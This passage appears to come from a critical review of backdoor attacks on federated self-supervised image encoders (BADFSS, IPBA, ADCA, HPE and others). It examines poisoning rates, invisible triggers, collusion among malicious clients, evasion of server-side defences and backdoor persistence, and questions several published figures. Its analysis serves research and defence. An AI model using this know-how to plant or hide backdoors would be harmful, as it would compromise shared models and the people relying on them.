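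If 1% means a share of the client's own images, it equals exactly 100 images on CIFAR-100, which is every target-class image the client has. This reading fails on Tiny ImageNet too, because the client would need 200 target-class images and has only 100. It also conflicts with the 2% maximum for CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the client's images belong to the target class. The client may instead have used several copies of each image, with the trigger in different places.

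This uncertainty makes comparisons with other attacks at "1%" unreliable on datasets with many classes, but it doesn't necessarily make BADFSS look stronger than it is. If 100 distinct pictures were enough on CIFAR-100, the attack needs fewer distinct pictures than the stated rate suggests. Wang and colleagues, who introduced HPE, criticise BADFSS for relying on a high poisoning rate, but Zhang and colleagues report that it remained effective at 0.4%, which is 200 images on CIFAR-10.

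### One client of 80, but one upload of eight

Zhang and colleagues also tested a single malicious client in larger federations, where the server used 5 of 20 clients per round in one test and 8 of 80 in the other. With 80 clients and similar data, the ASR was 92.24% on CIFAR-10 and 85.92% on CIFAR-100. These results do not necessarily mean that an attacker needs only 1.25% of the clients.

However, the server picked the malicious client in every round and drew only the others at random. The malicious client therefore supplied one of the eight encoders in each average, or 12.5%. If the server had drawn all eight clients at random from the 80, the malicious client would have taken part in about 10 of every 100 rounds, and its average contribution over all rounds would have been 1.25%.

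The 80-client test also has too few images per client. Splitting CIFAR-10 equally among 80 clients gives each one 625 images, of which about 62 belong to the target class. Those 62 images are 0.12% of the dataset, so the malicious client could not have poisoned 1% of it with distinct target-class images. The test's accuracy figures for similar and uneven data also have the same digits after the decimal point on all four datasets, for instance 73.44% and 65.44% on CIFAR-10.

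A separate CIFAR-10 experiment gives a better idea of how much random selection would weaken the attack. The malicious client attacked only at fixed intervals, and Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that scaled up its updates to outweigh the benign ones.

| Attack takes place | ASR, BADFSS | ASR, with scaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| every round | 96.05% | 96.48% |
| every 2nd round | 96.58% | 96.12% |
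| every 4th round | 87.27% | 92.91% |
| every 8th round | 84.57% | 87.95% |
| every 16th round | 72.84% | 85.35% |

Attacking every other round did not lower the ASR, but attacking every sixteenth round lowered it by 23 points. Even then, about six attacks in 100 rounds left a strong backdoor. This fits the slow decline that Wang and colleagues measured for Qian et al.'s attack. Scaling the updates recovered about half of the lost ASR at the longest interval, although scaled updates would be easier to clip, as they were in BAGEL's one-shot attack.

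If the server picked five of 20 clients at random each round, the malicious client would take part every fourth round on average. The interval experiment suggests an ASR of about 87% at that frequency, compared with the 95.67% that Zhang and colleagues measured with guaranteed selection. In the 80-client federation, the client would take part every tenth round on average, which suggests an ASR between 73% and 85%. The true figure could be lower, because the malicious client would contribute an eighth of each average it joined, rather than a fifth as in the five-client federation.

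Random selection would also produce irregular gaps. With a 10% chance of selection per round, the malicious client has a probability of $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, of missing all of the last 16 rounds before the server releases the encoder. A fixed schedule never leaves such a long gap. With random selection, the average ASR over many runs might hide some in which the backdoor had faded considerably.

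### Weaker results when the classifier's dataset differs

All these results come from classifiers for the same dataset on which the clients had trained the encoder. A reusable encoder should also work for other datasets, and later tests found BADFSS much weaker on them. In *IPBA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used BADFSS as a baseline for their own attack, again with one malicious client among five and 1% poisoned data. They obtained the following ASR values.

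| Encoder trained on | Everyday objects | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.35% (STL-10) | 70.21% | 56.38% |
| STL-10 | 68.32% (CIFAR-10) | 69.93% | 54.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 51.29% (STL-10) | 46.54% | 41.97% |

These values are well above the rate expected without a backdoor but far below the original 85% to 96%. BADFSS was also less well hidden, because the STL-10 classifier built on the Tiny ImageNet encoder classified 75.71% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.58% without an attack.

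Two other papers with the same first author report similar results. In HPE's tests, BADFSS reached 47% to 74% with encoders trained on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. When Wang and colleagues tested ADCA, they measured 60% to 72% for BADFSS.

The three papers should not count as independent confirmations. For an STL-10 encoder and a GTSRB classifier, the HPE and ADCA papers both report an ASR of 60.28% for BADFSS and 65.94% for BadEncoder. One paper describes using MoCo v2 with five clients and the other SimCLR with 25, so results identical to two decimals are very unlikely. Jiale Zhang, the first author of BADFSS, also co-authored all three papers. That makes a basic misunderstanding of the attack less likely, but no separate group ran these tests.

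Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to BADFSS's assumption that the encoder and the classifier use the same dataset. The attack ties its trigger to a class in the malicious client's images. If those images show animals and vehicles, the attacker has no picture of a yield sign to use as a target, and a traffic-sign classifier will assign triggered images to whichever sign happens to have similar embeddings. The attacker could add pictures of yield signs to the client's data, just as an attacker using BAGEL can choose one as the reference image.

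Missing classes can't be the whole explanation. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 have nine classes in common, yet BADFSS did no better between those two datasets than on traffic signs. Changing datasets doesn't defeat every attack. In HPE's tests with an STL-10 encoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack of Qian et al. reached an ASR of 88.34%, while BADFSS reached 60.79%.

The choice of which images carry the trigger may account for part of this difference. Qian and colleagues put it on all kinds of images, so their encoder learns to let the trigger override the rest of the image. BADFSS, like the attack of Saha and colleagues, puts it only on images of the target class, so the encoder doesn't learn this. A plot of embeddings in IPBA's paper also shows BADFSS's triggered images clustered apart from clean images. A classifier has no training examples in that region, so its predictions there could easily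 change from one dataset to another.

The training settings are another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.032 and five local passes per round, whereas the IPBA and HPE tests used 0.001 and three passes. Smaller steps could leave the backdoor weaker. IPBA's switch from MoCo v2 to SimCLR probably matters less, since BADFSS reached 93.44% with SimCLR in its original tests. None of the three comparisons includes a classifier for the encoder's own training dataset. Testing BADFSS on such a classifier with the new settings would show whether the change of dataset or the training caused the weaker results.

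## IPBA: a trigger that people cannot see

BAGEL and BADFSS use small patches as triggers, which anyone who looks at the picture can notice. In 2025, Wang and colleagues presented the Imperceptible Perturbation Backdoor Attack (IPBA) at ECAI, a European AI conference. IPBA instead makes slight changes across the whole picture.

Faint triggers already existed for supervised learning, but they hardly work in FSSL. WaNet, for example, slightly warps an image. When Wang and colleagues tried to plant it in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, an STL-10 classifier put 11.91% of triggered images in the target class, compared with 10.73% without any attack.

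### Why contrastive training works against faint triggers

IPBA builds on INACTIVE, an attack on centrally trained encoders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind BADFSS, introduced INACTIVE in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. They attribute the failure of faint triggers to the augmentations used in contrastive learning. With their SimCLR settings, 80% of training views have their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue randomly changed, and 20% are converted to greyscale. The loss trains the encoder to ignore these changes, so the encoder treats a trigger that only makes a picture a little darker or warmer as another random change.

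Zhang and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Suppose the encoder $f$ has learned its task perfectly, so that $f(A_1(x)) = f(A_2(x))$ for every image $x$ and any two augmentations $A_1$ and $A_2$. If the trigger $T$ is one of the augmentations, then $f(T(x)) = f(A_1(x))$. A triggered picture of a ship gets the same embedding as any other augmented copy of that picture, so a classifier will still label it a ship.

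Real encoders never learn the task perfectly, and a malicious client can retrain its copy to break the equality. But the benign clients train towards the equality again in every round. This training therefore counteracts a faint colour change more directly than a white square, which no ordinary augmentation resembles.

WaNet bends the image without changing its colours, so the proof doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders also learn to ignore small changes that resemble the augmentations. In their tests, a SimCLR encoder poorly distinguished WaNet images from ordinary augmented copies. When they used BadEncoder's loss to plant WaNet in centralised training, its average ASR over six pairs of datasets was 10.93%. Two Instagram filters, whose colour changes are easy to see, averaged 25.90% and 21.46%, although one reached 72.95% on a traffic-sign classifier.

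A trigger can still work when it resembles the augmentations. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the IPBA team on attacking centrally trained encoders, reports that CTRL's triggered images were also hard to tell from augmented copies. Yet CTRL's faint pattern reached an ASR between 40.91% and 66.85% in IPBA's federation.

### A trigger generator with three goals

IPBA learns its trigger. A small network, the generator, takes a clean picture $x$ and returns a slightly altered version $x'$, so each picture gets its own changes. The malicious client trains the generator to minimise

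$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ste}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The alignment term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ moves the embedding of $x'$ towards that of a target-class image, as in BAGEL and Qian et al. The separation term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}}$ makes $x'$ differ from $\tilde x$, a copy of $x$ with the usual augmentations:

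$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dis}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{c\in\{H,S,V,L\}}\lVert c(x')-c(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $H$, $S$, $V$ and $L$ are the hue, saturation, value (a measure of brightness) and lightness of each pixel. Colour augmentation changes these properties, so the generator has to find a colour change that augmentation doesn't already produce. The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but without it, minimising the loss would make the two pictures more alike. One part of the published alignment loss also has the wrong sign for its stated purpose. Both errors are probably misprints.

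The stealth term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ste}}$ keeps triggered pictures close to clean ones in the feature space of a separate pre-trained network. It therefore need not conflict with alignment, which moves a triggered ship towards the trucks in the feature space of the encoder under attack.

Once the generator is ready, the client trains its encoder on the triggered images. The encoder's loss combines an alignment term with one that preserves the embeddings of clean images.

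### Measuring closeness with the sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one group must move to match another group, when the points are paired to keep the movement as small as possible. If each point is a single number, sorting both groups gives this pairing. Suppose three clean pictures have the values 0, 2 and 5, and three triggered ones have 6, 1 and 4. Sorting the second group gives 1, 4 and 6, so the gaps are 1, 2 and 1. The mean of their squares is 2, so the distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Pairing the numbers in their original order would give about 3.56.

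An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so there is no single order in which to sort the pictures. The sliced version, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, replaces this hard problem with many one-dimensional ones. It picks a direction in the embedding space, records how far along it each embedding lies, and sorts those positions. *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that in practice, people use a random sample of directions. With $S$ directions and $N$ pictures in each group,

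$$\mathrm{SW}^2 \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(a^{s}_{(k)}-b^{s}_{(k)}\big)^2$$

where $a^{s}_{(k)}$ and $b^{s}_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th smallest positions of the clean and triggered pictures along direction $s$. Using many directions matters because two groups can overlap along one direction and lie far apart along another.

Wang and colleagues write their loss as a sum over individual pictures, each compared with its original. For one pair, the sliced distance is the ordinary distance between the two embeddings times a constant. This may explain how a measure designed for groups can keep each picture looking like its original. If the measure were applied to a whole batch, it would only require the altered pictures to match the originals as a group.

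### Results over nine pairs of datasets

The main experiments used BADFSS as a baseline and had one malicious client among five. The clients trained a ResNet-18 encoder for 200 rounds, and the classifiers built on it were for datasets other than the one it was trained on. The table compares IPBA with WaNet and CTRL, and with IBA, a faint trigger from supervised federated learning.

| Encoder | Classifier | ACC, no attack | ACC, IPBA | ASR, WaNet | ASR, IBA | ASR, CTRL | ASR, IPBA |
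|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 75.14% | 72.82% | 11.91% | 10.14% | 66.85% | 96.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 82.84% | 78.64% | 7.71% | 35.41% | 62.07% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.52% | 71.03% | 12.45% | 30.91% | 45.91% | 92.83% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.21% | 87.19% | 11.48% | 27.07% | 61.97% | 99.94% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 76.32% | 74.83% | 4.41% | 17.29% | 61.28% | 97.41% |
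| STL-10 | SVHN | 56.47% | 60.42% | 15.24% | 14.13% | 49.36% | 99.53% |
| Tiny ImageNet | STL-10 | 89.58% | 87.15% | 12.60% | 10.44% | 47.14% | 99.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB | 78.32% | 75.75% | 10.51% | 9.38% | 49.85% | 96.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 73.67% | 71.86% | 13.93% | 18.75% | 40.91% | 95.25% |

IPBA reached an ASR above 92% on every pair, and average accuracy hardly changed. But its lead over the other triggers is partly due to how Wang and colleagues planted them. They planted the other three with BADFSS's training method, which reached only 42% to 70% even with BADFSS's own visible patch. CTRL came within 11 points of that patch on every pair, so a better training method might have helped it too. This objection is weaker for WaNet, which also failed with BadEncoder's loss in the INACTIVE experiments.

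Removing the generator's goals one at a time is a better test of what each contributes. These results are for an STL-10 encoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier. SSIM measures how similar the triggered picture is to the original, and identical pictures score 1.

| Goal removed | ACC | ASR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.13% | 99.94% | 0.9898 |
| separation from augmented copies | 90.35% | 42.32% | 0.9864 |
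| alignment with the target class | 62.25% | 9.68% | 0.9802 |
| closeness to clean pictures | 84.66% | 95.27% | 0.1937 |

Without the separation goal, the ASR fell by more than half but stayed well above the 12.81% measured without an attack. The clash with augmentation therefore weakens a learned trigger but doesn't disable it. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in central training, where removing the separation goal lowered INACTIVE's ASR from 99.58% to 67.84% for the same two datasets. Without the stealth goal, the attack still worked, but the trigger changed the pictures drastically.

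IPBA remained fairly effective under less favourable conditions. With very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), the ASR was between 90.77% and 93.65% on the three pairs tested. When the malicious client attacked only every sixteenth round, the ASR was 77.21% for the CIFAR-10 encoder and 80.51% for the STL-10 encoder.

The three no-attack accuracies published for IPBA's federated CIFAR-10 encoder may not all be new measurements. They are 75.14%, 82.84% and 63.52%, while the INACTIVE paper reports 76.14%, 81.84% and 61.52% for a centrally trained encoder with the same three classifiers. The digits after the decimal point match in all three pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a million times if the measurements were separate. A replication by another group would help, but even the IPBA team left the attack out of its later comparisons for HPE and ADCA.

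### How well the trigger is hidden

Wang and colleagues measured the trigger's visibility with SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS. PSNR, in decibels, rises as the pixel errors get smaller. LPIPS compares the pictures' activations inside a neural network, and 0 means no difference. For eight of the nine pairs, SSIM was above 0.98, PSNR was between 31.6 and 36.9 decibels, and LPIPS was below 0.005. These PSNR values correspond to a typical pixel error of about 4 to 7 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

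The weakest pair was a CIFAR-10 encoder with an STL-10 classifier, which had an SSIM of 0.9142, a PSNR of 22.19 and an LPIPS of 0.0311. The typical pixel error was about 20, which a careful viewer might notice.

These scores are no substitute for testing the trigger on people. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test for INACTIVE, whose triggers fooled people 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. BadEncoder's patch fooled them 6.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues still warn that people can detect slight colour changes. INACTIVE altered the pictures less than IPBA did, with an average PSNR of 41 decibels compared with under 33 for IPBA on the same six pairs of datasets, so the result may not hold for IPBA.

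### What invisibility achieves

The server in a federation never sees the clients' pictures, so an invisible trigger can't help a malicious client get past it. Invisibility matters later, when the attacker submits a triggered picture to a finished classifier and a person might look at it. A moderator would probably question a photo with an odd white square but not one with a faint tint.

An invisible trigger could also go unnoticed when people, such as a hospital's own staff, inspect a client's training data. Invisibility is less useful when the attacker controls the whole client, because the generator can add the trigger during training without storing any altered pictures.

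A practical drawback of IPBA is that its generator has to alter each picture after the camera has taken it, whereas an attacker can put a sticker on a real road sign. INACTIVE's trigger usually survived JPEG compression and added noise, so a similar trigger might survive an upload to a website. IPBA's experiments covered only digital images.

Software may also find a trigger that people miss. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to reconstruct a picture from its embedding, then compares the reconstruction with the original. If a trigger makes the encoder treat a ship as a truck, the reconstruction should look like a truck, however faint the trigger is. DEFUSE found 75.5% of the images with CTRL's trigger, and 77.0% of the images it flagged had the trigger. In a harder test, where only 1% of images had a trigger, it worked well against only one of the seven attacks,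 and that attack was not CTRL. Chen and colleagues did not test IPBA or INACTIVE.

IPBA is also designed to hide the embeddings of triggered pictures among those of clean ones. In a plot by Wang and colleagues, IPBA's triggered embeddings mixed with the clean ones, unlike BADFSS's. This could help the attack evade software that examines embeddings, and Wang and colleagues report that several existing scanning tools missed the backdoor.

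The attacker must also hide the malicious model from the server, which examines weights or the embeddings that uploaded encoders produce. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues tested IPBA against six server-side defences: Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLARE and EmInspector. The ASR stayed between 90.45% and 95.67% for the CIFAR-10 encoder and between 96.91% and 99.71% for the STL-10 encoder. No defence lowered the ASR by as much as six percentage points.

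This is more likely due to the term that preserves clean embeddings, which BAGEL and Qian et al. also use, than to the faint trigger, which probably had little to do with it. Wang and colleagues also prove that IPBA doesn't stop the federation's training from converging, but the proof assumes that the malicious client's gradients stay close to honest ones. To find out whether invisibility helps the attack evade the server's defences, they would have to train a visible patch with the same encoder loss and test it against the same six defences.

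## Attacks built to survive averaging: UBA, ADCA and HPE

Benign clients weaken a backdoor in the global encoder in every round, even if its trigger is hidden from people. The server averages the malicious weights with benign ones, which shrinks the malicious clients' change. The benign clients then train the averaged encoder on clean images and overwrite part of what remains of it. Researchers call the combined effect dilution. In UBA and ADCA, the malicious clients try to counter dilution by combining their encoders between rounds. In HPE, the malicious client changes weights that benign training rarely alters.

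### A simple model of dilution

In the rough model that explained the jump in Qian et al.'s results, malicious clients with a share $m$ of the averaging weight restored the backdoor's strength $b$ to 1 in their own copies each round, and benign training removed a fifth of it. If each benign client's training removes a share $\rho$ instead, then

$$b_{t+1} = m + (1-m)(1-\rho)\,b_t, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad b = \frac{m}{m+\rho-m\rho}$$

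When the malicious clients leave, $m$ becomes 0 and the backdoor loses a share $\rho$ of its strength each round. The table works this out for $m = 0.2$, using illustrative figures rather than experimental results.

| Share erased per round | Strength during the attack | 10 rounds after | 50 rounds after | 100 rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.25 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
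| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Suppose a downstream classifier stops responding to the trigger when the strength drops below 0.5. With $\rho$ at 10% per round, the backdoor would fail four rounds after the malicious clients left. Doubling their share to 40% would raise the starting strength to 0.87 but delay the failure by only two rounds. With $\rho$ at 0.1% per round, the backdoor would last for almost 700 rounds. Extra malicious clients therefore help the attack mainly while they are present, and a lasting backdoor requires a low $\rho$.

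### Combining encoders between rounds

Wu, Ma and colleagues introduced UBA in 2024. Five of its six authors also worked on EmInspector. In UBA, the malicious clients form a union and average their encoders among themselves. Wang and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce dilution, and they develop the idea further in ADCA, published in February 2026.

Malicious clients usually begin each round with the global encoder, in which the backdoor is already diluted. ADCA's malicious clients begin with a joint encoder of their own. Each trains its copy with a loss like BAGEL's, which ties clean embeddings to those of the global encoder. The clients then pool their changes to form the joint encoder for the next round:

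$$J_{t+1} = J_t + \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,d_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{a_j}{a_1+\dots+a_M}$$

Here $J_t$ is the joint encoder in round $t$, $M$ is the number of malicious clients, $d_j$ is the change that client $j$ made, and $w_j$ is that client's weight in the average. The weight depends on $a_j$, the sum of two scores that compare client $j$'s network with those of the other malicious clients and with the last global encoder. One score compares the spatial patterns of the filters, and the other compares the channels. Wang and colleagues call this weighting "attention".

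Each score lies between 0 and 1, so the weights may not differ much. If one of five clients had a total of 1.3 and the others 1.1 each, it would supply 23% of the average instead of 20%. In the formula, the global encoder only influences the weights, although Wang and colleagues describe the joint encoder as a fusion with the global one. What the benign clients have learned therefore reaches the joint encoder only through the loss on clean images. This could cause trouble over a long attack, because federated averaging works best when all clients start a round from the same weights.

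Under the dilution model, collusion should help only if one round of local training is too little to restore the backdoor fully. Otherwise, the starting point makes no difference. Suppose local training closes only half the gap to full strength, with $m = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Malicious clients that start from the global encoder would keep the global backdoor at 0.56. If they shared a joint encoder, their own copies would approach full strength and the global backdoor would settle at 0.71. After they left, the backdoor would fade at the same rate in both cases, since collusion doesn't affect $\rho$.

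Wang and colleagues tested ADCA with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The server picked 10 at random in each of 25 rounds, and the selected clients trained a ResNet-18 encoder with SimCLR for three passes over their data. The table compares ADCA with UBA, BadEncoder and DBA, the supervised attack that introduced split triggers, which Wang and colleagues adapted to encoders.

| Encoder | Classifier | ACC, no attack | ACC, ADCA | ASR, BadEncoder | ASR, DBA | ASR, UBA | ASR, ADCA |
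|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.91% | 75.24% | 64.37% | 63.78% | 70.85% | 96.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.13% | 80.56% | 62.78% | 57.98% | 65.33% | 96.11% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 83.64% | 82.78% | 70.95% | 65.32% | 69.14% | 94.93% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 73.78% | 73.69% | 65.94% | 56.34% | 61.72% | 85.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.51% | 71.04% | 65.96% | 64.56% | 63.25% | 95.27% |
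| CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | 75.67% | 74.53% | 61.53% | 60.52% | 66.43% | 91.78% |

ADCA's ASR ranged from 85.6% to 96.6%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. It also worked in a federation of 80 clients, ten of them malicious, where the server used 20 clients per round. With similar data, the ASR was between 89.36% and 93.37%. In that test, Wang and colleagues made sure that every round included at least one malicious client, but random selection would have excluded all ten in only about one round in 20.

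The size of ADCA's lead is harder to explain. UBA, which combines collusion with ordinary weighted averaging, beat DBA by less than five points on average. ADCA beat UBA by 27 points, although its main change to the collusion is to use different averaging weights. Differences in the loss or the training settings may account for much of this gap.

An experiment that removes one component at a time should settle the question, but Wang and colleagues' table and text contradict each other. The full attack reached an ASR of 96.34%. In the table, it fell to 69.58% without collusion and to 87.16% without the split trigger. The text swaps the two lower figures. The table seems more likely to be correct, because DBA also splits the trigger without collusion and reached only 56% to 65%. If so, collusion added about 27 points and splitting the trigger about nine.

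Malicious clients that collude must also exchange encoders outside the federation in time for the next round. This is easy for one attacker who runs five fake clients, but harder for five separate organisations.

### Does splitting the trigger help?

Each malicious client in ADCA trains with only one piece of the trigger, as in DBA and the split version of Qian et al.'s attack. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared trigger makes the malicious encoders too similar and is easily diluted, while separate pieces are harder to detect and last longer. However, a piece is a weaker signal than the whole trigger. *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks that split the trigger often need more poisoned data or more time.

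The results for the other attacks don't support a general advantage for splitting the trigger. DBA, which splits it, had a lower ASR than BadEncoder, which uses a whole trigger, on all six pairs of datasets. Qian and colleagues had already found that splitting never raised the ASR of their own attack.

Research on supervised federated learning helps explain why split triggers gained a better reputation. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, November 2026) reviewed 19 studies of attacks that several malicious clients carry out together. None of the studies compared a split trigger with a whole one planted by the same number of attackers. The original DBA experiments, for example, compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, to one attacker with the whole trigger.

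Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger in 875 training runs. They gave the whole trigger to one attacker, the whole trigger to four attackers, or one piece to each of four attackers, and kept the clients, their data and the selection of clients the same. They also ran some tests with 14 attackers. Adding attackers raised the ASR in every case, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 points. When the whole and split triggers had the same opportunity for tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

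The ASR depended on where the pieces were placed. After 100 benign rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it was 9.6 points lower than with the whole trigger when the pieces were close together, as in DBA, and 16.6 points higher when they were in the four corners of the image. For ADCA, however, Wang and colleagues found that placing the pieces in the corners lowered the ASR considerably. They suggest that a convolutional network can't combine such distant pieces because it processes small regions. That explanation is doubtful, because the embedding combines information from the whole image and Lian and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned the corner pieces well. The difference may come from training with labels rather than embeddings, but neither group compared the two.

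Split training also changes what the attacker needs to activate the backdoor. In Lian and colleagues' main experiments, the most effective single piece typically reached 86% of the whole trigger's ASR. When the attackers had trained with the whole trigger, one piece reached only 19%. Wang and colleagues tested ADCA only with the whole trigger. If its encoder behaves the same way, a small piece might be enough to activate the backdoor, and anyone searching for the whole trigger could miss it.

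### HPE: weights that benign clients rarely change

HPE, or Hallucinated Positive Entanglement, also dates from February 2026 and shares several authors with ADCA. It is designed to make each poisoned image more effective and to keep benign training from weakening the attack. It doesn't require collusion. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly with one malicious client among five, using MoCo v2 and 1% poisoned images.

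The first step creates synthetic positives, which are extra embeddings that don't belong to any real image. The client takes the embedding $v$ of a triggered image and groups similar embeddings from MoCo's queue into clusters. It then picks a random cluster centre $P$ and moves from $v$ towards it along an arc:

$$v(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Phi)}{\sin\Phi}\,v + \frac{\sin(t\Phi)}{\sin\Phi}\,P$$

where $\Phi$ is the angle between $v$ and $P$, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The client stops before another cluster centre becomes the closest. Suppose $v$ lies exactly on its own centre and $P$ is 60° away. The boundary between the clusters is then at 30°, where the similarity to $v$ is 0.87. Any point before it can serve as a synthetic positive.

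The loss pulls the other view of the triggered image towards these points, so the encoder learns to spread the trigger's effect over a wider region around the original embedding, as if it had seen more poisoned images. This may explain Wang and colleagues' finding that the attack still worked well with only 0.2% of images poisoned, or 100 images for CIFAR-10.

A second loss term treats different target-class images with the trigger as positives for one another, much as BADFSS's supervised loss does. The trigger is the main thing these images share beyond their class, so the encoder should respond to it strongly despite cropping and other alterations. Putting the trigger on target-class images can't by itself explain why BADFSS transferred poorly to new datasets, because HPE does the same and its ASR was above 91% on all eight pairs of encoder and classifier.

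The remaining step addresses dilution directly. The malicious client tracks which weights change least when it trains on clean data, and restricts the backdoor to those weights. Benign clients train with a similar loss, so they should also change these weights little, which lowers $\rho$ in the dilution model. The client also keeps its whole encoder within a fixed distance of the last global encoder, which makes the upload look less unusual.

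This works only if the malicious client's images resemble those of the benign clients. A client with pictures of animals might misjudge which weights matter for vehicles. Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack on supervised learning, uses a similar idea, and independent evidence for it is mixed. When Lian and colleagues adapted Neurotoxin to their experiments, it did worse than an ordinary single attacker, although they caution that their version may have been weaker than the original.

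HPE lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points across these eight pairs. Wang and colleagues also try to prove that the encoder's ordinary loss still converges to its minimum, but they show only that the combined loss converges and assume that the ordinary loss then reaches its minimum too. For example, if the ordinary loss is $\theta^2$ and the attack loss is $(\theta-1)^2$, each with half the weight, the combined loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$, where the ordinary loss is 0.25 instead of 0. The measured accuracy is better evidence that the attack is hard to notice.

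The attack also worked in larger federations. When the server used 10 of 25 clients in each round and exactly one of them was malicious, the ASR was between 87.91% and 94.29%. The malicious client had only a tenth of the averaging weight in this setup, but there was one in every round. With very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), the ASR was between 88.32% and 94.77%.

The figures for uneven data need some caution. Four of the eight ASRs that Wang and colleagues list for encoders without an attack (10.70%, 4.79%, 6.36% and 11.72%) are identical to values that Qian and colleagues had published in 2024. There, the values were for classifiers for different datasets, not federations with different $\alpha$. Four exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggest that someone copied part of the table, although they concern the baseline rather than HPE's own results.

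### After the malicious clients leave

Malicious clients may restore a backdoor in every round, so a high ASR during an attack doesn't show that the backdoor lasts. Lian and colleagues therefore count only the ASR after the last malicious update as evidence of persistence. Wang and colleagues claim that ADCA is more persistent than earlier attacks, but by this standard the claim has no support, because they don't report what happens after the malicious clients stop.

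Wang and colleagues did run such a test for HPE. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, built a classifier for STL-10, and removed the malicious client. They compared HPE with the alignment attack of Qian and colleagues.

| Attack | ASR when the attack stops | 50 rounds later | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | 99.41% | 98.32% | 96.13% |
| Qian et al. | 95.75% | 82.92% | 58.72% |

HPE lost about three percentage points in 100 rounds, while the other attack lost 37. The middle value for Qian et al.'s attack, 82.92%, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues state that the backdoor had kept 93.91% of its original ASR at that point, but 82.92% is only 86.6% of the original 95.75%. An ASR of 89.92% would match the stated percentage, so a digit was probably misprinted. The figures for the 100th round are consistent with each other.

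Whichever value is right, Qian et al.'s backdoor faded faster in the second 50 rounds than in the first. The dilution model predicts this, because the classifier's outputs change only when the embeddings cross its boundary. HPE's decline also sped up slightly, from 1.1 points in the first half to 2.2 in the second, so a longer test might have shown a much larger drop.

The same effect makes it difficult to tell why HPE lasted longer. Suppose benign training weakens two backdoors by 0.5% per round, one starting at a strength of 1 and the other at 0.7, and that a backdoor fails once its strength falls below 0.5. The weaker one would fail after 68 rounds and the stronger one after 139. At round 100, only the stronger one would still work, although both faded at the same rate. HPE's synthetic positives alone could have given its backdoor a higher starting strength, regardless of the choice of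 weights. Testing HPE without the restriction on weights would distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The test covers only one pair of datasets, and the learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.05 in the ADCA experiments. Smaller steps probably overwrite a backdoor more slowly. Both attacks had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but HPE might not keep 96% at a higher learning rate. In the studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, a supervised attack called FCBA also lasted a long time, with an ASR of 79.5% on CIFAR-10 after 120 benign rounds.

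*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) treats this fading as a possible defence. In its setting, trainers update a model one after another, without averaging their weights. It defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of honest steps before the ASR falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, and counting rounds instead of steps, Qian et al.'s backdoor lasted between 50 and 100 rounds, and HPE's lasted more than 100.

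Seddik and colleagues also model how long it takes to plant a backdoor. An honest step leaves the attacker's earlier progress intact in the best case for the attacker and erases it in the worst. If a fifth of the trainers are malicious and the backdoor needs five malicious steps, planting it takes 25 steps in total on average in the best case and about 3,900 in the worst, where the five must be consecutive. Federated training is easier for the attacker than the worst case because averaging mixes malicious and benign updates from the same round, so some of the backdoor survives.

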